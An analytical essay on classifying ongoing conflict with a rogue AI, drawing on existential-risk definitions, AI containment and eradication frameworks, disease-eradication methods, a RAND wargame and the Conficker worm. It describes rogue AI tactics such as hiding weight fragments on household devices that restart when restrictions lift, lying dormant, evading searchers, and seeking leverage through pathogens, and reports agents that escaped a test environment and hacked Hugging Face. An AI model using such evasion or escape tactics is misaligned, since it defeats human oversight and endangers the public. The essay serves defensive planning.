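# Ongoing conflict with a rogue AI as an outcome separate from recovery and permanent loss

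## Recovery, permanent loss and disasters whose cause remains active

An AI disaster could lead to ongoing conflict with a rogue AI, in which the system that caused the damage survives and keeps acting against human attempts to stop it, while humans have neither recovered nor permanently lost. Writers on catastrophic risk usually sort disasters by whether humanity can recover from them. This works fairly well for a war or an asteroid strike, because the destruction eventually stops and the survivors either rebuild or fail to. The destruction may not stop if an AI system copies itself to new machines and resists removal. People who estimate the risk of such a conflict or fund defences against it need to know how to classify it.

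Such a disaster would usually start with a misaligned AI system, one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, describes two ways a system can become misaligned. Developers may train it on an imperfect stand-in for their goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

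Loss of control is much graver than either of those failures, neither of which is a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios where at least one general-purpose AI system is no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine human control, be inclined to do so, and be deployed with the access it needs to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could plausibly result even in human extinction.

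The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* introduced the phrase "extremely costly" to describe regaining control. The previous edition (2025) described loss of control as leaving "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and sets no condition about whether they can regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of definitions and found that they differ on, among other things, the possibility of regaining control. Because the 2026 wording includes cases where people could regain control with heavy losses, it also fits a world in which they are still suffering those losses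 and have not yet succeeded.

A rogue AI is one or more AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and act against human attempts to regain it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates "adversarial" loss of control, where a system intentionally works against its overseers, from "accidental" loss of control, where people gradually become dependent on AI or many systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. Only the adversarial kind involves a rogue AI. A rogue AI also doesn't have to control everything. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at higher ones. For example, a rogue AI could run on a large share of a country's computers while humans still govern the country, grow its food and operate its power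 stations.

### Permanence in the definitions of existential catastrophe

The category of permanent loss comes from the study of existential risk. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (published in Global Policy in 2013), defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or could cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's chances of a good future. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition omits the word "permanent", but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that Ord makes clear elsewhere that he means permanent destruction. Ord explains that humanity becomes locked into a bad set of futures, which could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable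 dystopia in which civilization remains intact.

When Andy Fitch asked him in an interview for examples short of extinction, Ord described a catastrophe that ruins the environment and leaves people unable to rebuild, "reducing us forever to the status of foragers". The definition requires the loss to be permanent, so the same catastrophe would not qualify if people returned to cities after a thousand years of foraging, however many had died.

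Bostrom's grading of disasters by scope also groups full recovery with many outcomes that nobody would call recovery. On his scale, a disaster that crushes humanity for numerous generations is "trans-generational", and it becomes existential only when it reaches all or almost all future generations. He calls any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe an "OK outcome", and his rule of thumb is to make such outcomes as probable as possible. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* drew a similarly loose distinction between "terminal" risks and "endurable" ones, after which people either recover or "find ways of coping with the fallout".

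Coping with a disaster is different from recovering from it. Recovery strictly means that society functions again, humans are in control, and the cause of the disaster no longer acts. Permanent loss means human extinction or an irreversible loss of control or potential. In most disasters, the cause stops acting on its own. An asteroid strikes once, and a nuclear war ends when the combatants stop firing. Bostrom suggests that even after a global thermonuclear war, one might expect people to rebuild civilization eventually, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur. One possible explanation is that an adversary survives.

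The closest outcome in his scheme is "recurrent collapse", an endless cycle of ruin and rebuilding. He thinks this would take a cause strong enough to bring down global civilization, too weak to cause extinction, and able to return each time people rebuild to a certain level, whatever they have learned from earlier failures. It is hard to think of a natural hazard that fits this description. A rogue AI would seem to fit if it stayed dormant during the rebuilding and became active again once there was enough hardware to run on.

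### Two worlds with the same damage

Suppose a rogue AI disables power grids and supply chains, a hundred million people die, and governments shut down networks and data centres on several continents to stop it. On the day the attacks stop, the death toll and the damage would be the same whether the shutdown had destroyed every copy of the AI or a copy had survived.

Containment stops a rogue AI from operating freely but doesn't necessarily destroy it. Eradication removes every working or restorable copy, after which people can safely lift containment, for example by switching networks back on. Gruetzemacher, who calls eradication "threat neutralization", argues that lifting containment without it would probably bring the threat back at nearly its earlier size. In his hypothetical case, an AI splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before its defeat and hides the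 pieces on household devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program detects reports that governments are relaxing their restrictions, it restarts the AI. The AI might run very slowly, but it could draw on the lessons of one failed attempt.

Rebuilding can begin at once if the cause of the disaster is gone, but if a rogue AI is still active, the emergency measures have to stay in place. These measures do harm themselves. Days without digital networks could break supply chains, and a loss of power endangers everyone on life-support equipment. The AI might also use any data centre that people repair, and while it remains active it could still cause a permanent loss.

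Gruetzemacher holds that people could pursue recovery under containment alone, though it would be harder and more painful. He also considers leaving some measures in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring power but keeping the networks disconnected. This is a looser sense of "recovery" than the strict one, and "rebuilding" would describe it better, because a society that cannot reconnect its computers in case the AI becomes active again is still coping with the disaster.

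Stix and colleagues place loss-of-control scenarios on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. The two worlds are equally severe but differ in persistence. However, the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues name increase in both severity and persistence. "Deviation" covers minor harm that is relatively easy to contain, "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "Strict" loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. Both worlds would presumably count as Bounded, so a reader could not tell from the label alone which one still had an enemy in it.

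### Whether two classes are enough

The best argument against a third category is that either humanity eventually gets rid of the rogue AI and regains its prospects, which is recovery, or it never does, in which case the loss was permanent all along. On this view, "ongoing conflict" describes uncertainty about which of the two has happened rather than a separate outcome. Listing it beside the other two in a risk estimate may also count the same catastrophe twice.

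Two of Bostrom's arguments about other situations apply fairly easily to a conflict with a rogue AI, and give reasons to expect that it would eventually end. He argues that the probability of remaining in a cycle of collapse shrinks with every further cycle, so over a longer period humanity is more likely to leave the cycle, either by reaching technological maturity or by going extinct. He also thinks it perhaps unlikely that wars between major powers would go on forever, since a treaty or a conquest would end them.

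One reply is that people need to classify a disaster before they know how it will end, and whether a loss is permanent depends on the whole of the future. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent, and points out that the observer could not be certain that it is. In another of her cases, a dictatorship has used advanced AI to lock in its rule, but only its inner core knows this, and everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a revolt that can never succeed. A government twenty years into a conflict with a rogue AI could likewise be unaware that it can never win, or it could be five years from victory. Its situation will turn out to be either recovery or permanent loss, but knowing this does not help the government decide what to do.

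The objector has a good answer to this: classify a conflict by its odds. That can be done before the conflict ends, and it needs only two classes. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition does not clearly settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say that it isn't, because the regime is just the sort of thing humanity should strive to avoid, but calling it one becomes very odd if people later escape, because then the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", which is the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves reaches a similar view and suggests that a "large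 fraction" might be 90 percent, though 50 would also be reasonable. If the threshold is 50 percent, and the harm done along the way is left aside, a conflict that humanity has an 80 percent chance of losing is an existential catastrophe on the day it starts, while one with a 20 percent chance of loss is not.

This approach is probably right for deciding how hard to work at preventing such a conflict. It helps less once the conflict has started, because the definition applies to events and the odds keep changing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that a single regime could bring two existential catastrophes, one when it takes power and another when the last hope of escape disappears. They also accept that an escape would be a "eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. A long conflict with a rogue AI might include several of each, and people living through it would still want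 a word for their condition between these events.

A conflict with a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending each year has a better than one-in-three chance of lasting more than a century. Bostrom can treat this as a detail because he is weighing the entire future, and on that scale he calls a delay of several million years "brief". The objection is sound on that scale, but it is much weaker for a health ministry deciding whether to let its hospitals go back online, or for a generation that spends its whole life under emergency rules. Their decisions may also affect how the conflict ends.

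The last reply is that a conflict might never resolve. Bostrom's argument depends on there being a real chance of resolution in each stretch of time. If that chance falls quickly enough as each side adapts to the other, there is some probability that the conflict never ends. Nobody has evidence on how the chance would change over time. The objector can still classify an endless conflict as a permanent loss if it destroys most of humanity's potential, and as an OK outcome if it does not.

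That answer is correct, and it also shows where the two-way sorting fails. A rogue AI could do some damage every year forever to a flourishing civilization that remains under human control. This would not be a permanent loss, but it would not be a recovery either, because the cause of the disaster would still be active. Every outcome must logically be either an existential catastrophe or something else, but "permanent loss" and "recovery" cover every outcome only if recovery means anything short of permanent loss. A planner could then no longer tell from the word "recovery" whether the danger has passed.

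Ongoing conflict with a rogue AI is a state the world can be in, possibly for a very long time, and people in that state face decisions that the labels "recovery" and "permanent loss" would not help them make. In most cases it is not a third ending, so anyone who includes it in a risk estimate has to say how it might end. The term works best as a description of the present, used with a judgement about the likely ending. It covers contested, endemic and stalemated states, which are proposed working categories rather than an established taxonomy.

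People disagree about whether an ongoing conflict with a rogue AI would ever occur. Gruetzemacher allows for circumstances in which containment prevents the worst outcomes, at least for some time, but the AI keeps trying to usurp human authority. He adds that people often dismiss these circumstances as unrealistic because they think humans would have no chance against a real superintelligence. If they are right, the conflict would end too quickly to need its own category. The category matters only if a rogue AI could survive an attempt to remove it without being capable enough to win.

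## Establishing whether the rogue AI is gone

When the attacks stop, people first have to work out whether they have eradicated the rogue AI, contained it, or done neither. A contained AI is quiet because of something people are doing, such as keeping a network switched off, and it should stay quiet for as long as they keep doing it. An AI that has merely gone quiet could resume its attacks whenever that suited its goals. A government might be unable to tell these three cases apart for months, but it can safely lift the emergency measures only if the AI has been eradicated.

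Gruetzemacher lists the usual steps for handling computer security incidents in order: detection, verification, response and recovery. Response consists of containment followed by threat neutralization, his term for eradication. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework, which is reasonable for an early attempt. But he also wants people to keep each emergency measure against an adversarial AI in force until they have verified that the threat is gone, so the decision to lift these measures depends on a step he doesn't describe. The nearest thing to a method for this step comes from people who eradicate diseases and invasive animals.

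### Containment and neutralization

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. Containment means taking away enough of these to stop the incident. He thinks people may well have to shut down infrastructure indiscriminately. They could therefore stop the attacks without learning whether any copies of the AI had survived, or where they were.

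The right kind of containment depends on whether anything is working against it. Accidental loss of control ends when somebody breaks the connection between the systems that are reacting to one another. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rule that halts US stock trading when prices fall steeply. Neutralization may then only require turning off the mechanism through which the systems were coordinating and restarting the machines in a diagnostic "safe mode". An adversarial AI adapts to whatever people do, so he recommends escalation instead. Officials deliberately authorize each step and do not de-escalate until verification is complete.

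He sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts:

- Class 0 stays within a single facility. It includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, and perhaps deploying another AI against the first.
- Class 1 shuts down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cuts networks and disables robots.
- Class 2 shuts down power and production. This would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether.

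His rule of thumb is that an incident justifies a class of containment once it does about as much damage as the containment would.

Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated adversary may have spread to consumer devices and other machines that they can't easily target. The attacks might then stop because the AI had lost most of its computing power, while copies remained untouched elsewhere, so silence wouldn't show that the AI was gone. He also describes a short window after an AI escapes, when it is capable but still relies on a few identifiable machines. People who act within that window have much better grounds for thinking they removed every copy than people who act after it has spread.

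Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment before neutralization "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions", even if the AI has not hidden any copies in advance. He expects that disabled copies would probably start running again by default as people relaxed the measures. Society would, if anything, be worse off the second time, because its stocks of food and medicine would already be depleted.

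Neutralization therefore has to happen while containment is still doing harm, and that harm grows the longer neutralization takes. Gruetzemacher discusses two hypothetical tools that Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, proposed in 2025. One is a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for the rogue AI and destroy it. The other, "digital vermin", would multiply through computer systems and compete with the rogue AI for resources, which might expose it or at least slow it down. The hunter/killer would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so people would need a way to verify that they still controlled the hunter/killer.

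Indefinite containment is the only method Gruetzemacher calls "surefire". He expects that a surviving AI would not reveal itself during containment, and that people would be very tempted to switch everything back on. Replacing the networks and computers outright would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to an existential catastrophe.

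### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials have long had to distinguish diseases that are gone from diseases they are holding down. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle reports the grades that specialists discussed at a 1997 workshop. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level. Elimination means reducing either the disease or the infection to zero within a defined area. Control and elimination both require continued measures. Eradication is the permanent reduction of infection to zero worldwide, after which "intervention measures are no longer needed". The highest grade, for which the specialists could give no example, is extinction, meaning the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory.

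The grades carry over to a rogue AI fairly well. If the AI still disrupts a few hospitals each year and people tolerate that level of harm, they have achieved control. A country that has cleared its own machines but must still inspect all traffic from abroad has achieved elimination. In a proposal published by the CDC, some specialists suggested replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication" and letting a region end its measures once it no longer risked importing the disease. A region could hardly meet that condition for a rogue AI while it stayed connected to any place where the AI survived.

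Eradication of a rogue AI covers stored copies, so it is stricter than eradication of a disease and closer to what Dowdle calls extinction. Smallpox counts as eradicated even though laboratories kept the virus, because frozen virus does not become active on its own. A stored copy of an AI, however, might come with a program that restarts it. A copy that the developer keeps offline and under guard is more like the frozen virus, and a sensible government might lift containment while that copy still existed, although the strict definition would not allow it.

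Under these grades, indefinite containment is control or elimination, not recovery. Suppose people restore power, keep the old networks disconnected for good, and never hear from the AI again. Society functions and humans are in control, which meets two of the three conditions for recovery. The third condition, that the AI isn't acting, only makes sense if it means the AI would stay inactive without the containment measures. Indefinite containment keeps those measures in place, so the conflict is still going on.

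I think this standard is too strict where the remaining measures are a small burden and a failure would be minor. Countries that have eliminated measles keep vaccinating against it, and nobody thinks they are still in a measles disaster. Similarly, if people had rebuilt their computers so that they hardly noticed the restrictions, it would be pedantic to insist that they had not recovered. But the comparison does not hold for a world that has lost its old networks and where one careless reconnection could restart the attacks. An official describing such a world should at least state which measures remain and what burden they impose, since the word "contained" conveys neither.

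### How smallpox officials declared an end

Smallpox is the best example of people correctly declaring such an end. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. An independent commission of scientists from 19 nations certified eradication in December 1979, according to WHO's *Smallpox*, and the World Health Assembly accepted its conclusions in May 1980. Countries could then stop routine vaccination and stop requiring it of travellers. Stopping too soon would have left people unprotected, so officials had to convince the whole world that the absence of reported cases meant the disease was gone.

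Smallpox was unusually easy to confirm as eradicated. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, explains that the virus had no animal reservoir, that infections without symptoms were rare and did not spread, and that the virus did not lie latent in the body. If nobody was visibly ill, there was no naturally occurring smallpox. The virus also had to keep infecting people to survive, so a surviving chain of infection would have produced hundreds of cases over time. Officials waited at least two years after the last known case before certifying eradication. The choice of two years was arbitrary, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, outbreaks came to light 10 to 34 weeks after officials thought transmission had stopped, well within the two-year wait.

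Officials also tested how well their teams searched. In western Africa, teams looked for old smallpox scars on children's faces. Some children were bound to have them from the years when the disease was common, so a team that found none had probably not searched properly. Health services there had also noticed cases of monkeypox, Lassa fever and Ebola, which suggested that they would have noticed smallpox. People hunting a rogue AI could test their search teams by planting harmless programs on machines across a network and counting how many the teams found.

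The choice of commission members also mattered. A senior Brazilian health official chaired the first commission, for South America, although Brazil was the main country under examination, and the commission reviewed the records rather superficially. For Indonesia, the organizers invited members from Australia and Malaysia, the neighbours with the most to lose from a mistake. Both members arrived very doubtful that the disease was gone, which the organizers welcomed because sceptics who changed their minds would be more convincing. Indonesia's own representative told the members to go anywhere and ask anything.

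AI developers have not been as open. In 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realizing. OpenAI let in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, but limited METR's investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack. METR used AI models to help analyse what the agents had done, and its chief scientist said that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis. A commission working under those conditions would have a poor basis for certifying that a rogue AI was gone.

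### Where the comparison with a virus fails

Unlike a virus, a rogue AI could hide on purpose. It could follow the search, learn what behavior the searchers look for, and avoid that behavior. Some diseases are also very hard to detect, and *Smallpox and Its Eradication* notes that officials could not have certified the end of tuberculosis by looking for sick people. But tuberculosis doesn't become harder to find because people are searching for it.

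A rogue AI could also lie dormant. Smallpox had to keep spreading or die out, and rats that survive on an island breed until somebody sees one. A stored copy of an AI needs neither food nor a new host, so it does not necessarily become easier to find over time. The search may even get slightly harder as memories fade and budgets shrink. Hardware also fails and owners throw old devices away, but this affects whether a copy survives, which is a separate question from whether anyone would notice it.

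Systems that warn of the start of an incident do not solve the problem either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale from Level 0, where nobody has observed any indicators of loss of control, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Such a scale can be useful as an incident escalates, but it cannot confirm that the rogue AI is gone, because an AI that survived undetected would produce the same reading as one that had not survived.

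### What silence is worth

Silence is still evidence, and it is possible to work out how much. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, review the methods that pest controllers use to estimate the probability that a species is absent when nobody has detected it. The same reasoning, applied to a rogue AI with a constant detection rate, gives

**P(the AI survives, given silence) = p·exp(−λt) / (p·exp(−λt) + 1 − p)**

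Here p is the probability that the AI survived, as people judged it when the quiet period began, λ is the monthly rate at which they would detect a surviving AI, and t is the number of quiet months. The chance of hearing nothing for t months is exp(−λt) if the AI survives and 1 if it is gone, assuming no false alarms. The formula divides the probability that the AI survives unnoticed by the total probability of hearing nothing.

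Suppose people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the AI survived, and they would detect a survivor at a rate of 10 percent a month. The chance that a surviving AI goes undetected for 24 months is exp(−2.4), or about 9 percent. After 24 months without a detection, the probability that the AI survives therefore falls to about 8 percent. If the AI lies low and the detection rate is only 1 percent a month, that probability is still about 44 percent after 24 months, so the lack of detections is only weak evidence that the AI is gone.

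Nobody would know which detection rate applied, so the last column below assumes that people's monthly chance of detecting a surviving AI is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent.

| Quiet months | Chance of survival at 10% a month | At 1% a month | Rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23% | 47% | 37% |
| 24 | 8% | 44% | 30% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 35% | 22% |
| 120 | under 0.1% | 23% | 13% |

These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured a detection rate for a hidden rogue AI. In these examples, the first quiet year or two mostly rules out a careless survivor. After that, almost all the remaining probability is that a stealthy one survives, and each further quiet month is weaker evidence that the AI is gone. Pest controllers often declare success at 95 percent confidence. Starting from even odds, reaching that level would take about two and a half years if the chance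 of detecting a surviving AI were 10 percent a month, and almost 25 years if it were 1 percent.

When the detection rate is low, the final estimate of whether the AI has survived depends mainly on the starting estimate. Ramsey and colleagues imagine two islands where people have put out poison for rats, one completely covered and the other with large gaps. The same search finds no rats on either island, but it should leave people more confident about the first. Similarly, if a thorough removal had cut the AI's initial chance of survival from 50 to 20 percent, 24 months without a detection at the 1 percent rate would lower it only to about 16 percent. The better removal would reduce the chance far more than the two years of waiting. A credible starting estimate would be hard to get, though, because rogue AI has no record like the more than a thousand successful island eradications that pest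 controllers can draw on.

Containment may also make inactivity weaker evidence that the AI is gone, because an AI on a machine without power cannot reveal itself. Malaria officials recognized a similar problem. Before registering an area as free of the disease, they required three years without transmission, the last two without general mosquito control. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be to reconnect one isolated region and watch it closely. This should raise the chance of detecting a careless surviving AI, but a patient one could recognize the trial and wait for the rest of the world to reconnect.

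Checking region by region also lets errors accumulate. Ramsey and colleagues consider ten zones, each of which managers have declared clear with 95 percent confidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are clear is only about 60 percent. An AI that can copy itself across a network could restart the conflict from a single missed zone.

### A test of the method in Nigeria

It is harder to confirm that polio is gone than smallpox, because polio often spreads without symptoms. Nigeria recorded a case of wild poliovirus in July 2014 and no more in the months that followed. In *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, Famulare (2015) used data up to March 2015 to estimate an 84 percent chance that the virus was gone. If it was not, he put the chance of a new case by the end of 2015 at 95 percent or more. No case was recorded by then, but in July 2016 the virus turned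 up in the north-eastern state of Borno.

Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, later reanalysed the same period without detections using a more detailed model. They started from roughly even odds that the virus was gone and estimated that Nigeria's surveillance had a 5 to 9 percent chance each month of detecting it at the low level they were testing for. After 23 months without a detection, their model gave an 85 percent chance that the country was free of the virus. The simple formula gives 83 percent if the monthly chance of detection is 7 percent. By August 2020, when officials declared wild polio eliminated from Nigeria, the model's estimate had risen to 98 percent.

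The return of the virus does not refute the 85 percent estimate, because a sound estimate of 85 percent still leaves a survivor about one time in seven. The reason it returned is more troubling. *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* explains that civil unrest had kept vaccinators and surveillance teams out of parts of Borno for several years. Yet Nightingale and colleagues found that the standard measure of how well districts were reporting cases of paralysis stayed far above its target almost everywhere. Surveillance looked good on average while the virus was in a place the searchers could not enter. The virus was there because of a war, but a rogue AI could seek out such places deliberately, for example in a country that refused inspections.

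### Declaring victory too early, or never

Ramsey and colleagues name two errors. People may declare eradication while survivors remain, or they may keep searching after the last one has gone.

If people declare the rogue AI gone too early, the mistake may become clear when attacks resume after they lift containment. But the new attacks could come from a different AI, so investigators would need a way to match it to the old one. Geneticists made a comparable match in Nigeria, where they found a weak link between the 2016 virus and one last seen in the region in 2013. This suggested that the virus had been there all along rather than arriving from abroad. A surviving AI might also wait for years before attacking again, so a quiet first year after reconnection does not prove that the declaration was right.

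The opposite error is to keep the networks off indefinitely after the AI is gone. This is harder to notice because no event exposes it, and it would feel like sensible caution to the people doing it. Each unexplained power cut would revive the suspicion that the AI survived. Under the formula, silence can never make survival more likely, although it does make it more likely that any survivor is stealthy. Some officials might still mistakenly argue that the silence proves how clever the AI is.

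In principle, the best time to stop surveillance is when the cost of continuing it plus the expected cost of a false declaration is lowest. Ramsey and colleagues observe that many managers instead concentrate on avoiding a false declaration, because they fear losses that are hard to quantify. That is understandable when caution means another season of trapping. With a rogue AI, stopping too late and stopping too early could both kill people. Stopping too late might mean more years of broken supply chains, though less so in a society that had prepared for shutdowns, and stopping too early might mean a second war. There would be no particular reason to adopt a 95 percent threshold from pest control.

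A high probability of success also doesn't settle which measures to drop. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* estimated a 91 percent chance in October 2015 that the virus was gone from Kano, but did not support cutting back vaccination in the immediate future. Officials facing a rogue AI could decide on each measure separately, and restore hospital power long before they reconnected data centres. It would also help to write down in advance which search results, over how long a period, would persuade them to lift each measure. If they can't think of any result that would, more searching won't help, and they have to choose between replacing the machines and living with the restrictions.

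## Telling contested, endemic and stalemated states apart

The three states of ongoing conflict differ mainly in what the rogue AI can still do. If officials cannot show that the AI is gone, they have to plan around it, and a sensible plan depends on its remaining abilities.

In a contested state, control is shifting and either side could still win. Humans win if they eradicate the rogue AI, and the AI wins if humans permanently lose control. In an endemic state, the AI persists at a bounded level and does recurring harm without threatening overall human control. In a stalemated state, neither side can defeat the other without losses it is unwilling to accept, whether or not they have made an agreement.

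The definitions of endemic and stalemated states seem to overlap, because people living with an endemic AI have also found no acceptable way to remove it. The difference is that an all-out attack by the AI would not threaten overall human control in an endemic state, whereas in a stalemate it could end that control, or at least do so much damage that people do not dare to provoke the AI.

### Four questions and a table

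An official can classify a conflict by asking who controls what, whether control is shifting, how much harm the conflict does each year, and whether either side could end it without unacceptable losses.

An inventory of who controls what could start with the five kinds of infrastructure Gruetzemacher lists, including data centres and power. It should also cover weapons and government decisions. Ministers have little control over those decisions if they sign whatever an AI drafts and could not safely refuse.

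Officials would compare inventories from two dates to see whether control is shifting. They should count computing power and factories as well as attacks, because an AI that spends a year building without attacking is still strengthening its position. The right interval between inventories depends on how fast each item can change, which might be days for a network and months for a factory.

Yearly harm includes harm from countermeasures. In an endemic state, last year's figure should predict next year's fairly well, but in a contested state it is of little use for prediction. A stalemate could do almost no harm for a decade and then kill millions when it breaks down, so officials cannot distinguish it from an endemic state by a low figure alone.

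It is hardest to establish whether either side could end the conflict. Humans might have to go months without networks, and the AI might have to risk destruction, which would matter to it if its goals give it a reason to survive. The answer depends on the AI's abilities and goals, both of which it may be hiding.

| Question | Contested | Endemic | Stalemated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls what? | Both sides hold important systems | Humans hold nearly everything important, and the AI holds scattered machines | Each side holds something important that the other cannot cheaply take |
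| Is control shifting? | Yes, and the direction could reverse | Only within a narrow range, or slowly in the humans' favour | Hardly at all |
| How much harm each year? | Hard to predict | Recurring and fairly steady | Possibly low, but very high if the standoff breaks |
| Could either side end it at an acceptable cost? | Perhaps, and either side might | The AI could not, and humans cannot find every copy or will not pay to | Neither side could |

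It is easiest to start by asking whether an all-out attack by the AI could threaten overall human control. If it could not, the state is endemic. If it could, the conflict is contested when control is shifting and stalemated when it is not. A conflict that one side is certain to win within weeks fits none of the three states, and it would be clearer to say that eradication or permanent loss is under way.

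### Changes that move a conflict between states

A contested conflict becomes endemic when people take away what the AI would need to win but fail to remove its remaining copies. For instance, they might retake every large data centre while the AI survives on old household devices. The conflict becomes stalemated instead if the AI obtains something that makes further attacks on it too dangerous, such as a stock of pathogens.

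An endemic conflict can become contested again if people reconnect hardware too early or the AI finds a new way to break into machines. It could also turn directly into a stalemate if the AI gained the ability to make a serious threat before anyone noticed.

A stalemate ends when one side stands to lose more or less by fighting than before. A vaccine against the AI's pathogen might reduce the problem to an endemic one. A new weapon on either side, or a false belief that winning would now take few losses, could restart the fighting. Any of the three states can also lead directly to eradication or permanent loss.

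Some of these changes would not be visible. If an AI were secretly preparing to attack, the conflict could look endemic until the attack began, so any label is only the best current estimate.

### A contested case: the Robot Insurgency exercise

No government has yet fought a war with a rogue AI, but some officials have rehearsed the first week of one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organization RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 participants, including current and former US officials. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

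In the first of two turns, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

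On the four questions, this looks like a contested state. Humans still run the government and the armed forces, while the agents hold factories and an unknown share of the world's machines. Control has shifted towards the agents within a week. The yearly harm is unknown, since multiplying 26 deaths by 52 would assume that the opening attack was typical of every week.

It is less clear that either side could still win. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. In every run, participants wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, and they considered options from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. If the pessimists were right, the scenario shows the early days of a permanent loss. "Contested" is a reasonable label for the second turn only because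 participants could not tell whether they could still win.

In the first turn, participants struggled most to work out whom they were fighting. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government in a contested state could therefore spend the decisive week preparing to fight the wrong opponent. Participants thought some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

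Participants also doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale, or that it knew which ones to turn off first. They asked for shutdown switches, manual backups, and communications that the agents could not have compromised. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because civilians might wreck equipment that the response needed.

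These findings usefully identify what experienced people look for and lack in such a conflict, but they are much weaker evidence of how the conflict would go. The game stops a week after the attack, just when the participants have learned who the enemy is, so it cannot show whether their second set of decisions would have worked. The designers wrote the scenario in advance, and its assumption that the agents had already spread worldwide accounts for much of the participants' pessimism. A two-turn game also cannot show whether control would keep shifting or settle into a standoff. Smith and colleagues call the results an "initial view" and plan further runs in which participants have better tools.

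### An endemic case: the Conficker worm

Conficker, a self-copying program that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, is a good example of an endemic state, although it was not an AI. It qualifies because researchers counted infected machines for years after its creators had lost control of them.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) explain in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* how defenders contained the Conficker worm. Each day, infected machines tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses for instructions. The attackers needed to register only one of these addresses, so the defenders had to block them all. An industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, mostly succeeded. It also pointed addresses at its own servers, which recorded every machine that contacted them.

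The defenders twice made small errors in March 2009, and the attackers used them to update some of the infected machines. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between machines. In April the attackers used it to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. Investigators later valued the scheme at $72 million. A contained rogue AI could presumably exploit a lapse in the same way, and it might improve itself far more.

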